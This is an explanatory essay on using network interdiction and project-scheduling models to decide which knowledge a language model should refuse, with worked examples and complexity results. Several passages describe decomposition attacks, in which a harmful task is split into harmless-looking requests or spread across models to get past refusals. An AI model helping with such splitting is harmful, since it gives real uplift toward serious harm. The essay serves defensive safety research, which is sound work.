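# Choosing which knowledge a language model should withhold: what network interdiction models can and cannot tell us

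## Harmful tasks built from harmless answers, and the idea of blocking a path

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. The companies that offer them to the public train them to decline some requests, mainly those for help with serious harm, so they have to decide which knowledge a model should withhold. This is hard because a person can often produce a harmful result by combining several answers that are each harmless.

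Operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning under limited resources, uses network interdiction models for a similar problem. A defender uses these models to choose which few roads, rail lines or border crossings to block so that an opponent's best remaining route is as difficult as possible. Whether they can also help a developer choose which answers to withhold depends on how closely a body of knowledge resembles a road network.

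### How a model comes to refuse

Late in training, developers teach language models to refuse some requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. The model first imitates examples that contain a request, reasoning about a written safety policy, and a suitable answer. It then produces its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. In the older version of the method, the rating depended on whether the model had refused when it should have. As a result, the model guessed the user's intent from the request and then either complied in full or refused outright.

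A boundary of this kind works well against open malice but poorly for dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. Yuan and colleagues put two wordings of the same technical question about pyrotechnics to o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It answered the neutral wording in full and refused the blunter one, though both requested the same information. Their replacement, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, rates the answer and gives less weight to the asker's presumed intent. The rating multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so an answer that plainly breaks the policy scores zero however useful it is, while a general overview of a delicate subject can still score well. This lets a model withhold information by degrees, but not yet reliably. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests models on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task, found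 that minor paraphrases can change their behaviour.

Training is only one of the layers that can withhold an answer, and it makes little difference to the person seeking the answer which layer does so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, also lists filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and monitors that look for signs of malicious use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns users in its usage policy that real-time safeguards may block certain outputs.

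A refusal affects everyone who sends the same request. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, illustrates this with 1,000 different people asking which household chemicals are dangerous to combine. Most of them are curious or careful, and the information is easy to find, so the model should probably answer. For other tasks, the possible harm is so great that the model should decline even if only one asker in a million could do damage. Decisions about how to respond are therefore "more like policies than individual choices". Closing a road is similar because it stops legitimate traffic too.

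### A task spread over many requests

Judging requests one at a time fails when no single request reveals the harm. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with fraud. A well-trained model will refuse to explain how to swindle elderly people, but a would-be swindler can instead ask narrower questions that honest people also ask, and infer much of the refused answer from replies that are each acceptable on their own.

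The model in this story works as intended, whereas a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules. Someone attempting a jailbreak wants a particular forbidden output and either gets it or doesn't, but the swindler wants information and learns some of it from each reply. Glukhov and colleagues call this gain in knowledge "leakage", and they argue that a model could resist every jailbreak and still leak.

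A decomposition attack pursues a harmful task through separate requests that each look harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines it more exactly as a harmful intent h and a sequence of requests q₁, …, qₖ that together accomplish h, though no single qᵢ does. Taken literally, this is a weak condition, because almost any complicated task has parts that do not suffice on their own, and some of those parts may be obviously suspicious. The attack is hard to catch because many people have good reasons to ask for the parts, which is a fact about the people asking that cannot be settled by inspecting the request.

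*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a real case from a threat report, in which people applying for remote jobs under false identities used language models to draft cover letters and answer interview questions. A cover letter for a fraudulent application reads like any other, so the provider had to reason over many sequences of requests to find these users.

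In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) described "Mosaic Prompts", in which attackers collect permitted pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something forbidden. They concluded that no filter could guarantee safety without severely limiting the model's usefulness, and they wanted developers to treat this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) extended the concern to attackers who use several models. An attacker can combine a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that mostly does not, and the capable model can then contribute to harm without producing a malicious output. Later in 2024, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* added the term "decomposition attack" and a way to measure what such an attack extracts.

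Researchers then built benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing attacks and defences. Brown and colleagues built the first benchmark for misuse spread over many independent queries. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) assembled 253 tasks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. They found that agents often refused a harmful task when they saw it whole, but refused far less often when they saw it in parts. In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues added about 6,200 transcripts, with labels for the point at which harm begins, because detecting misuse after the harm is done is of limited use.

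According to *Magnet* (2026), a proposal for tracking what one user obtains across sessions, many common detection systems still largely assume that a harmful request will be visible within a single conversation. Anthropic's constitution mentions users who split a harmful task into innocuous-seeming chunks, and suggests that thinking in terms of policies can help. That seems right, but it leaves open which chunks a policy should cover.

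### What an answer adds

Some harmless-looking answers matter a great deal to an attacker and others hardly at all. The usual measure is uplift: how much better an attacker does with a given model than with the best alternative already available. Brown and colleagues write it as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share of them that the attacker completes with help from a strong, guarded model, and r_weak is the share that a weak, unguarded model completes when someone simply asks it. If the weak model manages 20 tasks in 100 and the attacker with access to the strong one manages 65, the uplift is 45 percentage points.

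The subtraction matters because most existing safety tests, Brown and colleagues found, contained tasks that a web search or an unguarded open-weight model could already solve. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. On such tasks the uplift is small whatever the strong model does, so a refusal protects nobody.

Glukhov and colleagues compare the attacker's beliefs before and after the exchange, but that baseline is debatable. An ignorant attacker can learn a lot from a textbook fact, even though the model's answer adds almost nothing to what the library already offers. For deciding what to withhold, comparing the answer with the best available alternative seems more useful, because refusing to state a fact that is one search away inconveniences every honest asker and delays an attacker by only a few minutes. An awkward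 consequence is that the right refusals change whenever the alternatives improve.

### Blocking the best route

An interdiction model has two parties, a defender and an attacker, also called interdictor and evader, or leader and follower. The defender moves first, blocking or lengthening some of the links in a network within a limited budget. The attacker sees these changes and takes the shortest route left. The defender anticipates this and chooses the changes that make that route as long as possible.

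Suppose a smuggler can get from a port to an inland town by three routes, which take four, five and nine hours. The four-hour and five-hour routes cross the same bridge. The defender can close one stretch of road. Closing a stretch that only the four-hour route uses delays the smuggler by one hour, because the five-hour route is still open. Closing the bridge leaves only the nine-hour route, a delay of five hours. The bridge matters only because of its position. Most people crossing it are going to work, so a defender who judged each stretch separately by whether it looked like a smugglers' road would probably never pick it.

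*On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (Ketkov and Prokopyev, 2018) traces perhaps the earliest example of the method to a 1955 report on the Soviet railway network, which the research institute RAND wrote for the US Air Force. *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* (2009) recounts how fear of nuclear smuggling later revived interest in it. In that setting, blocking a link could mean placing a radiation detector on it.

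To apply the road model to knowledge, each point in the network can represent a state of knowledge, and each arc, or directed link, a step from one state to the next, such as learning a fact or getting a procedure to work. The attacker starts with what an ordinary person knows and wants to become able to cause a particular harm. Each step takes time, money or effort, and a helpful answer from a language model reduces the amount needed. The developer, as defender, can block a step by having the language model refuse to answer, but this makes it less useful. An interdiction model might help identify which steps to refuse. It might reveal an innocent-looking question on which every easy route depends, the equivalent of the bridge, or show that an alarming question is not worth refusing because there is an easy way around it.

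Ketkov and Prokopyev assume, as most of the field does, that the attacker sees what is blocked before choosing a path. This assumption fits language models quite well, since users find out what a model refuses by asking. Four other assumptions are more doubtful.

1. The defender knows the network. Military planners had railway maps, but nobody has a full map of the ways to learn something harmful. Interdiction research does offer partial remedies. Ketkov and Prokopyev study a defender who starts with a fragment of the map and learns the rest by watching the attacker's routes, and *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics* (2026) looks for blocks that perform well across many plausible networks. Ketkov and Prokopyev also give the attacker complete knowledge of the network, however, and that is an odd fit here. An attacker who already knew every step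 would have much less reason to consult a model.

2. The arcs are separable, so that the defender can block one and leave the others as they were. A bridge is one thing in one place. An answer about chemistry or accounting may help with a dozen steps at once, several of them entirely legitimate, and the knowledge needed for a single step may arrive in fragments from many answers, no one of which is the step.

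3. The defender can measure the budget. In the simplest interdiction models the budget is a number of arcs: block at most k. For a developer it is mainly the usefulness it is willing to lose, and that has no natural unit. Yuan and colleagues mention a blanket rule against answering virology questions as an example of excessive caution, and most people would agree, but agreeing that a price is too high is a long way from being able to state it. The price will not be zero, in any case. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence which limits leakage must give up some usefulness.

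4. The defender controls the arcs. Once the bridge is closed, no smuggler drives over it. A developer controls only the answers of its own models, and the same step may remain open through a search engine, a library, a human expert or, as Jones and colleagues stress, somebody else's model. In that case a refusal removes nothing from the network. It puts the step back to the length it would have had without the developer's model, and if the next-best source is nearly as good, that is hardly longer than before.

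## The shortest-path interdiction model

Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest-Path Network Interdiction*, gave the smuggler's problem the form from which later papers still start. In their network, which has a start s and a goal t, blocking an arc either destroys it or makes it longer. Yeh (2026), in *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction*, restates their model compactly. With each arc labelled by its two end points, it reads

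max over x, min over y: Σ (cᵢⱼ + dᵢⱼxᵢⱼ) yᵢⱼ, subject to Σ rᵢⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ B

Both sums run over all arcs, and ij stands for the arc from point i to point j.

- cᵢⱼ is the length of the arc before anyone blocks it.
- dᵢⱼ is the delay that blocking adds to it.
- xᵢⱼ is the defender's decision: 1 to block the arc, 0 to leave it alone.
- rᵢⱼ is what blocking the arc costs the defender, and B is the total budget.
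- yᵢⱼ is the attacker's decision: 1 if the route uses the arc, 0 if not. The y's have to form one unbroken route, so the attacker leaves s once, arrives at t once, and leaves every point in between as often as reaching it.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside. For a fixed set of blocks x, the sum is the length of a route with its delays included, and the minimum picks the shortest such route. The maximum then picks the blocks that make this shortest route as long as possible. (A defender who places detectors wants to catch the attacker rather than slow them down, and needs a different objective.)

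For a language model, cᵢⱼ is the effort a step takes an attacker who has the model's help, and cᵢⱼ + dᵢⱼ is the effort it takes with the next best source. The delay dᵢⱼ is therefore the model's uplift on that step, and r is the usefulness lost by refusing. A developer will rarely have these numbers or a full map of the steps, and some harmful projects need many steps completed together, which a single path cannot represent. It is still worth seeing what the interdiction model does when given these numbers.

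### An example with eight arcs

The arcs, with lengths in days of work, are s-a (1), a-b (1), b-t (2), a-c (2), c-t (2), s-b (6), s-c (6) and s-t (20). They give the attacker five routes from s to t.

| Route | Length in days |
|---|---|
| s-a-b-t | 4 |
| s-a-c-t | 5 |
| s-b-t | 8 |
| s-c-t | 8 |
| s-t | 20 |

Assume that blocking an arc removes it entirely and uses one unit of the budget. With a budget of one, the defender should remove s-a. This closes the two quickest routes, so the attacker's shortest remaining route takes 8 days. Removing any other single arc leaves a route of 5 days or less. With a budget of two, the defender should remove b-t and c-t, which leaves only the direct route of 20 days.

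The best pair does not contain s-a. A defender who blocks the worst step first and then the next worst, which computer scientists call a greedy method, starts with s-a. No second block then helps, because the routes s-b-t and s-c-t share no arc and one of them always stays open. The greedy defender therefore gets 8 days, whereas the best pair gives 20. This shortfall has no upper limit. If the direct route took 1,000 days, the greedy defender would still get 8 and the best pair would give 1,000.

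Like the smuggler's bridge, the arc s-a is the best single arc to remove but is not in the best pair. Developers can make the same mistake with refusals if they rank questions by how dangerous they look and refuse from the top down, which is a natural way to work. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A developer who tested refusals one at a time, measuring how much each slowed an attacker, would discard c-t, because removing it alone leaves the quickest route at 4 days. Removing b-t alone adds only one day, but removing both adds 16.

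The answer also depends on how much a block delays the attacker. If blocking an arc adds only 3 days, blocking b-t and c-t gives 7 days, whereas blocking s-a and b-t gives 8, the most that two blocks can achieve. Blocking b-t and c-t is better only when the delay exceeds 4 days. So two developers with the same map and budget should refuse different things if their attackers have different alternatives. As those alternatives improve, the best refusals in this network move from the last steps back towards the shared first step.

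### Turning two problems into one

Standard solvers work with a single objective, so they can't easily handle a minimum nested inside a maximum. Israeli and Wood replaced the inner minimization with its dual, a maximization problem with the same optimal value, which leaves a single maximization to solve.

Suppose each point is a knot and each arc is a piece of string as long as the arc. If we pull the knots s and t apart, they stop when the shortest chain of strings between them goes taut. The largest distance we can put between them is therefore the length of the shortest route, so we can find this minimum by solving a maximisation problem.

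In symbols, give every point i a number πᵢ, its distance label. Set πₛ = 0, and require for every arc that

πⱼ − πᵢ ≤ cᵢⱼ + dᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

Adding these inequalities along any route from s to t cancels the labels in between, so πₜ is at most the length of that route. The largest possible πₜ is therefore the length of the shortest route, which it reaches when each point is labelled with its shortest distance from s, since those labels satisfy every inequality. When nothing is blocked in the example, these labels are 1 for a, 2 for b, 3 for c and 4 for t.

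The defender and the dual problem now both maximise, so the two maximisations merge into one:

max over x and π: πₜ, subject to πⱼ − πᵢ ≤ cᵢⱼ + dᵢⱼxᵢⱼ for every arc, πₛ = 0, Σ rᵢⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ B, and every xᵢⱼ equal to 0 or 1

This is a mixed-integer program, meaning that some unknowns (the x's) must be whole numbers and others (the π's) need not be. General-purpose software routinely solves such programs.

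To represent complete removal, d has to be so large that the attacker never uses a blocked arc, but a larger d than necessary can make the problem much harder to solve. *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* (Croella, Furini and colleagues, 2026) reports that Israeli and Wood suggested one delay for all arcs, for instance the number of points times the longest arc, which in the example is 5 × 20 = 100 days. Solvers begin by letting each x be a fraction, so with a delay of 100, blocking a tenth of an arc adds 10 days. For a budget of two, this relaxed problem has an optimum of about 77 days when the true answer is 20, and the solver must search a great deal to close the gap. A delay of 16 is enough to keep the attacker off every blocked arc in this network, and it lowers the relaxed optimum to about 21 days.

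Croella and colleagues worked out how small the delays can safely be in general. They tested this on networks where the defender must consider every pair of points at once. Within a half-hour time limit, they solved 190 of 229 instances with their best rule and 52 with the uniform delay. On the 196 instances where they could compare the relaxed problems, the average gap fell from 102.5% to 4.6%.

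### Proposing blocks and finding the best reply

Israeli and Wood also found methods much faster than handing the whole program to a solver. One is a version of Benders decomposition, a general technique for splitting an optimisation problem into two parts that exchange results. It is unrelated to decomposition attacks. One part proposes a set of blocks. The other uses an ordinary shortest-path calculation to find the attacker's best reply and adds that route to a list. The next proposal must make the shortest route on the list as long as possible.

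In each round, the length of the attacker's reply is a lower bound on the longest route the defender can force, because the defender's current plan achieves it. The defender's best result against the listed routes alone is an upper bound, because the attacker may have shorter routes that are not yet listed. When the two bounds are equal, the plan is optimal.

For blocks that remove arcs, Israeli and Wood recommended a variant in which each new proposal simply has to break every route found so far. On the eight-arc network with a budget of two, it could run like this:

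| Blocks proposed | Attacker's best reply | Length in days |
|---|---|---|
| none | s-a-b-t | 4 |
| s-a | s-b-t | 8 |
| b-t | s-a-c-t | 5 |
| s-a and b-t | s-c-t | 8 |
| b-t and c-t | s-t | 20 |

The defender would now have to break all five routes with two blocks. That is impossible because no two of the routes s-b-t, s-c-t and s-t share an arc, so breaking those three alone takes three blocks. The search therefore ends at 20.

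In a large network, the defender could never list all the routes in advance. Yeh explains that when several equally short routes lead to a point and several equally short routes lead onward from it, any route in can be combined with any route out, so just three routes in and four routes out make twelve shortest routes. A defender who blocks one known shortest route can therefore find that the attacker has recombined pieces of others. The same would hold for a developer who listed known ways to misuse a model and blocked each of them.

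Developers follow a rough version of this loop when testers find a way around a safeguard, the developer patches it, and the testers try again. Two differences seem important. First, the shortest-path calculation returns the attacker's best route, so when the loop stops the defender knows that no better one exists, whereas testers return only the best route they happened to find. Second, the loop can drop a block. In the last row above, the defender gives up s-a, which had initially looked like the obvious choice. A developer who only adds refusals would have kept s-a and, with two blocks allowed, would never have got past 8 days.

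### When the budget covers a complete cut

With three blocks, the defender in the example can remove b-t, c-t and s-t, which leaves no route from start to goal. These arcs are a minimum cut, the smallest set whose removal separates the two. Computers find minimum cuts quickly even in very large networks. So if blocking removes arcs and the budget covers a minimum cut, the interdiction problem reduces to finding one, and the max-min formulation is unnecessary. Croella and colleagues assume that the budget is too small for this, and they note that one minimum-cut calculation for each pair of start and goal can check the assumption.

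For a developer the assumption will nearly always hold, though for a different reason. A refusal only lengthens a step to what it would be with the next best source, and giving up more usefulness does not lengthen it further. If even one route consists entirely of steps that libraries or open-weight models also cover, no budget is large enough to block every route. The exception is a step for which the developer's own model is the only source. Refusing to help with that step removes the arc, at least until a competitor catches up. In most cases, then, refusals can only change how long an attacker needs to reach the goal.

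Another version of the model allows partial blocks. Croella and colleagues recount that researchers in the 1970s studied defenders who can lengthen each arc by any amount, using budget in proportion to the added length, and that standard network-flow methods solve this case efficiently. Yeh describes the best plan as one that evens out the competing routes until several tie. If the defender in the example has six days of delay to distribute, one best plan adds four days to s-a and one each to b-t and c-t. The shortest route then takes 9 days, and three routes tie at that length.

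This is relevant because developers no longer choose only between answering and refusing. A model trained as Yuan and colleagues describe can give a general overview and leave out the details, which lengthens the attacker's step by part of the full delay. The easy version would apply if usefulness fell in proportion to the delay added. That is a large assumption, since honest users may not miss the first detail withheld but may find the answer useless by the time the last is removed.

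### How hard the problem is

When blocks must be whole, the problem is hard. Its yes-or-no version asks whether the defender can, within the budget, make every route at least L long. Anyone can check a proposed set of blocks by computing the shortest route that remains. *On the Completeness of Several Fortification-Interdiction Games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) explains that the question therefore belongs to NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers a computer can verify in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of questions that a computer can also answer in polynomial time. *The two player shortest path network interdiction problem* (Busam, Schäfer and Ruzika, 2020) traces the proof that the interdiction question is NP-complete to a 1989 paper. NP-completeness means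 that a polynomial-time method for this question would give one for every question in NP, so P would equal NP. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ.

Small budgets are an exception, because the defender can try every combination of arcs. A network of 100 arcs has 161,700 sets of three, but a network of 1,000 arcs has more than 10⁴¹ sets of twenty, which is too many to try.

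One might settle for an efficient method that finds a good plan rather than the best one. With an approximation factor of 2, the method would always find blocks that make the attacker's route at least half as long as it would be under the best plan. Andersson (2008), in *Solving Min-Max Problems with Applications to Games*, cites a result by Khachiyan and colleagues that no efficient method can guarantee a factor better than 2 unless P = NP. That left open whether an efficient method could guarantee a smaller fraction of the best length, such as a third or a hundredth.

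Lee (2016), in *Improved Hardness for Cut, Interdiction, and Firefighter Problems*, showed that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to approximate the problem within any constant factor. Suppose some set of blocks would raise the shortest route in a directed network to length l, counted in arcs. Under the same assumption, it is NP-hard to find an equally small set that raises it even to a certain fixed multiple of √l. The problem stays hard even if the defender may use ten times as many blocks as the best plan and will accept a shortest route a tenth as long.

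The conjecture concerns colouring puzzles in which each rule links two items, so that the colour of one dictates the colour of the other, and the aim is to satisfy as many rules as possible. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture says, roughly, that even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reported it the next day, along with its certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The abstract in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) describes an efficient translation of 3SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, into these puzzles. The translated puzzle either has a colouring that satisfies nearly all the rules or has none that satisfies more than a tiny share, so telling the two cases apart is as hard as solving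 3SAT.

Lee's NP-hardness theorems assumed the conjecture, which has now been proved. Therefore, unless P = NP, no efficient method for shortest-path interdiction comes within any constant factor of the best plan on every network. Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT* that, with the conjecture proved, their own results on a different problem also depend only on P ≠ NP.

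These theorems should probably not worry anyone who wants to use the model much, because they concern the worst networks that someone could construct, and practical ones are often manageable. Yeh found provably best plans for the main part of an interdiction problem on eighteen small test grids, seventeen of them in under ten seconds, although larger grids were harder to solve. A map of one misuse pathway with a few dozen steps would be small by these standards, and obtaining the lengths would be far more work than computing the blocks. The theorems do rule out a simple scoring rule for questions that is quick to apply and reliably close to the best plan on every map.

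The problem is also hard to solve because the difficulties of a route's steps are added together. If a route is only as hard as its hardest step, the problem becomes easy. Andersson shows this for the opposite case, in which the attacker wants the route with the greatest capacity. In terms of difficulty, the defender considers only the arcs up to some level of difficulty and checks whether the budget covers a minimum cut of that smaller network. If it does, the attacker must face a harder step. In the example, blocking b-t and c-t cuts every route made only of steps of 6 days or less and forces the attacker onto the 20-day step, so the answer is the same as before. Where one step is much harder than the rest, this version would be a fair substitute for the full model.

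Boggio Tomasaz and colleagues study networks in which the traveler can first make some arcs immune to blocking. (Much of this literature is about protecting infrastructure, so it calls the blocker the "attacker" and the traveler the "defender".) They prove that this extra move raises shortest-path interdiction to a class believed to be harder than NP, and they note that such three-move problems have no compact single program like the one above. Someone makes this kind of protective move when they download an open-weight model or save a set of answers before a developer tightens a model's refusals.

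### One budget against many goals

A developer has one set of refusals to cover many possible harms and many kinds of attacker. Croella and colleagues study a problem with the same structure, in which a defender has one budget and a list of start-goal pairs. Within that budget, the defender removes arcs to maximise the sum, over all pairs, of the shortest remaining distance from start to goal. For misuse, the starts could represent what different people already know, and the goals could represent the harms they might aim at.

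Their small example has five points and ten arcs, and the shortest distances between all twenty ordered pairs of points add up to 81. With a budget of 1, the best plan removes an arc used by three of the four shortest routes out of one point, which raises the total to 100. With a budget of 2, the best plan raises it to 120. Removing the two arcs in that second plan separately would add 19 and 14, but removing both adds 39, because each was the detour around the other. Here too, a defender who valued each block separately would underestimate their combined effect.

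However, the sum is a questionable objective for a developer. In the same example, one pair of points is only one unit apart, and both of the best plans leave it that way because the defender gains more by lengthening routes elsewhere. A developer who followed this objective could delay twenty harms somewhat on average while leaving the easiest one as easy as before. The sum also weights every pair equally, so ten days of delay to a petty fraud count as much as ten days of delay to a catastrophe. Adding weights to the formula would be simple, but someone would have to justify the values chosen.

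*Valid Inequalities for Bilevel 0-1 Shortest-Path Problems* (2026) points out that several independent attackers can be combined into one. Each attacker gets a copy of the network, and the copies are joined end to end, so that the goal of one is the start of the next. The shortest path through the whole chain then consists of each attacker's shortest route, and its length is the sum of theirs. The combined network grows only in proportion to the number of attackers, so methods for the single-attacker problem still apply.

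The same paper writes the arc lengths as q(x) = Qx + q₀, where q₀ holds the original lengths and Q is a table of how much each of the defender's decisions lengthens each arc. A single decision may lengthen a dozen arcs, in one attacker's network or in several, whereas in Israeli and Wood's model it affects only one. This partly answers the objection that pieces of knowledge are not separate in the way roads are, because a refusal that affects many steps can have many entries in the table, though someone still has to fill them in.

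Cutting off several goals completely is harder than cutting off one. For a fixed number k of start-goal pairs, the obvious method is to find a minimum cut for each pair separately and remove all of them, which removes at most k times as much as the best joint plan. Lee proved, again assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, that it is NP-hard to guarantee anything better. The conjecture has now been proved, so the result no longer depends on that assumption. A defender may find steps that several harms share, and remove much less by blocking those, but no efficient method does this reliably on every network.

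Adding distances together also assumes that the defender is willing to trade one attacker's delay against another's. Busam and colleagues drop that assumption and consider two attackers who cross the same network with different arc lengths. The two could be an expert and a novice, since a step that takes one an afternoon could take the other a year. There is then usually no single best plan, only a set of plans in which slowing one attacker further means slowing the other less. In a 20-stage chain that they construct, with a budget of 10 blocks, this set contains 184,756 plans, each giving a different pair of delays.

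## Delaying a project whose steps must all be completed

Someone crossing a road network needs only one open route. Many harmful projects are more like building a house, where every required step must be completed and slow steps delay the others. Operations researchers use a second family of interdiction models for such projects. The defender still moves first with a limited budget, but tries to delay the project's completion as long as possible.

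### Critical paths and slack

A project network records how long each task takes and which tasks have to finish before others can start. Tasks that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so the project takes as long as its longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path. Gutin (2012), in *Dynamic interdiction games on PERT networks*, explains how to find it. (PERT is a planning technique the US Navy developed in the late 1950s.) Working forwards from the start gives the earliest time each task can begin. Working backwards from the end gives the latest time each can begin without delaying the project. The gap between the two times is the task's slack, and tasks on the critical path have none.

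If a block adds d weeks to a task that has s weeks of slack, the project finishes later by

max(0, d − s)

weeks, because the first s weeks of delay only use up time in which the finished task would have waited for something else.

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), a different team from the Brown and colleagues who measured uplift, illustrate this with six tasks in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*. Five of the tasks form the critical path. Each takes four weeks, with a week's gap before the next, so the project takes 24 weeks. Blocking any one of these five delays the project by two weeks. The sixth task is not critical. It runs alongside three of the others, takes 12 weeks and has two weeks of slack. Blocking it adds six weeks to the task, which delays the project by 6 − 2 = 4 weeks, twice as long as blocking a critical task. The team reports that military planners who saw this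 problem typically assumed the best plan would target critical tasks with long delays.

The critical path also changes once the defender has acted. Blocking the 12-week task makes it critical and leaves the three tasks beside it with four weeks of slack. Blocking any of those three next would not delay the project further, but blocking either of the other two critical tasks would add another two weeks.

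Slack matters for refusals because people can study while they wait. Suppose a refusal adds three weeks to an attacker's reading. If the attacker can do that extra reading during a five-week wait for a delivery, the refusal does not delay the project. A developer who knew only how much harder a refusal made each step would miss this.

But slack only absorbs delays in calendar time. If the attacker is limited by money or effort, all the extra reading a refusal causes adds to the total the project requires. A person working alone also has less slack than a team because they can do fewer things at once, so a refusal that could delay a lone novice by weeks might not delay a well-staffed group at all.

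### "All of these" and "any one of these"

In an ordinary project network, the attacker has to complete every task. Real projects usually allow some choice of method, and Crowston and Thompson (1967) added that choice to the network in *Decision CPM*. When several methods can do the same job, each with its own cost, duration and dependencies, the network includes them all. The planner picks one and must complete all of its tasks. Interdiction papers call these methods alternative technologies.

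A step that needs all of its inputs can't begin until the slowest is ready, so the defender can hold it up by delaying just one input by more than its slack. If a step needs only one of several inputs, it can begin when the quickest is ready, so the defender has to delay every input that would otherwise be ready in time.

Knowledge tasks mix the two. A baker whose bread keeps failing has to know what good dough looks like and notice what is wrong with this dough. A book, a class, a video or a language model can each supply the first, while the second comes from handling dough or from an experienced person in the kitchen. A language model that refused to describe good dough would therefore hardly slow this baker down, even though that knowledge is essential.

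The two structures interact in the following example. A small press wants to publish a translated novel, and a rival wants to delay it. The press needs permission from the author's estate, which takes 6 weeks. Meanwhile, it needs a clean copy of the text, which takes 2 weeks, and then a translation, which takes a freelancer 12 weeks or an agency 14. Typesetting takes 4 weeks and can start once the press has both the permission and the translation. Without interference, the press finishes in 2 + 12 + 4 = 18 weeks. Each block by the rival adds 8 weeks to one step.

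| Steps the rival blocks | Weeks to publication | Why |
|---|---|---|
| none | 18 | |
| permission | 18 | 8 weeks of slack absorb the delay |
| freelancer | 20 | the press switches to the agency |
| freelancer and agency | 26 | the press has no quick translator left |
| clean copy | 26 | both translators need it |
| clean copy and typesetting | 34 | every version of the project needs both |

Permission is essential, but blocking it is useless here. Blocking both translators takes two of the rival's blocks and achieves no more than blocking the clean copy alone. A step shared by every method is an attractive one for a defender to block, because the attacker can't avoid it by switching methods.

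Such a step may still have too high a cost to block. *MaxSAT Evaluation 2019* (2019) includes a small industrial control system in which one software agent needs the output of a second agent and a reading from either of two sensors. Disabling the second agent would stop the system, but the lowest-cost plan disables both sensors instead, at a total cost of 4, so disabling the second agent must cost more than 4. Developers will probably face this problem often. What every method requires is often general knowledge, such as how to plan an experiment or read a technical drawing, and a model that refused to help with it would be of little use to honest people.

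### A case study with three alternative routes

The most detailed published application is the 2009 study by Brown and colleagues, which models a country trying to build its first nuclear weapons in secret. The network has about 200 tasks, about 600 links between them, and three alternative routes through one part of the project. The country can choose a route and spend resources to speed up some tasks. The interdiction costs and the country's resource costs are fictitious, so the results show how the method behaves but do not forecast the course of any real programme.

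The modelled project takes 260 weeks without interference. If the defender delays two tasks in secret, the attacker carries on with the original plan and the project takes 356 weeks. If the attacker can see the two delays, change route and spend the money differently, the project still takes 348 weeks. Secrecy therefore accounts for 8 of the 96 weeks of delay.

That seems encouraging for anyone designing refusals, which are never secret for long. However, the small value of secrecy depends partly on the model applying the budget to each route separately. A defender with a budget of one can block a single task that all routes share, or three tasks, one on each route. The researchers justify this by assuming that the defender learns which route the attacker has chosen before the block is needed. The attacker therefore can't escape a block by switching to a route that the defender had no budget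 left to cover.

One type of task occurs in all three routes, in slightly different versions, and every plan that the algorithm found includes those versions. Brown and colleagues regard this as the key information for a policy-maker. The published lesson is to look for what the alternatives have in common, because a defender who concentrates on one route mostly leads the attacker to switch to another. It is less clear whether a language model's developer could apply this lesson with as little loss as the interdiction model assumes. One refusal might cover all three versions of a task, but if the versions drew on different knowledge, the developer would have to withhold three things and give up more usefulness for the same delay.

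In a separate set of runs, one block extended the project to 316 weeks and two extended it to about 350. The best plan found with three blocks reached 352 weeks, but the algorithm could not rule out a plan reaching up to 374. With four blocks, the best plan found reached 368 weeks and the upper bound was 387. Most of the achievable delay therefore came from the first two blocks. With two blocks, giving the attacker about a quarter more money shortened the project by roughly ten weeks.

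Brown and colleagues also assume that the basics of weapon design are well known and publicly available, partly because governments have declassified many details of early programmes. In their view, the main difficulty is obtaining the materials, which requires heavy investment in industry. If they are right, refusing to explain basic design would hardly delay the project.

Refusals can still be useful even in that case, because the modelled project also needs a great deal of expert labour. A language model that could stand in for scarce experts might shorten tasks that no public document shortens. The premise also applies to only one kind of project. In a project that needs little equipment and no controlled materials, knowledge could well be what the attacker lacks, and checking this requires a map of that particular project.

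### When one block slows several tasks

The models so far let the defender block tasks one at a time, but tasks often share an input. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2026), in *The Project Scheduling Interdiction Problem with Delay Groups*, give the example of the Boeing 787, whose assembly relied on about fifty main suppliers. Shortages of shared parts held up many assembly tasks at once, and the delays added up to years. In their model, tasks that depend on the same supplier, team or platform form a group. The defender chooses up to k groups and slows down tasks throughout each one.

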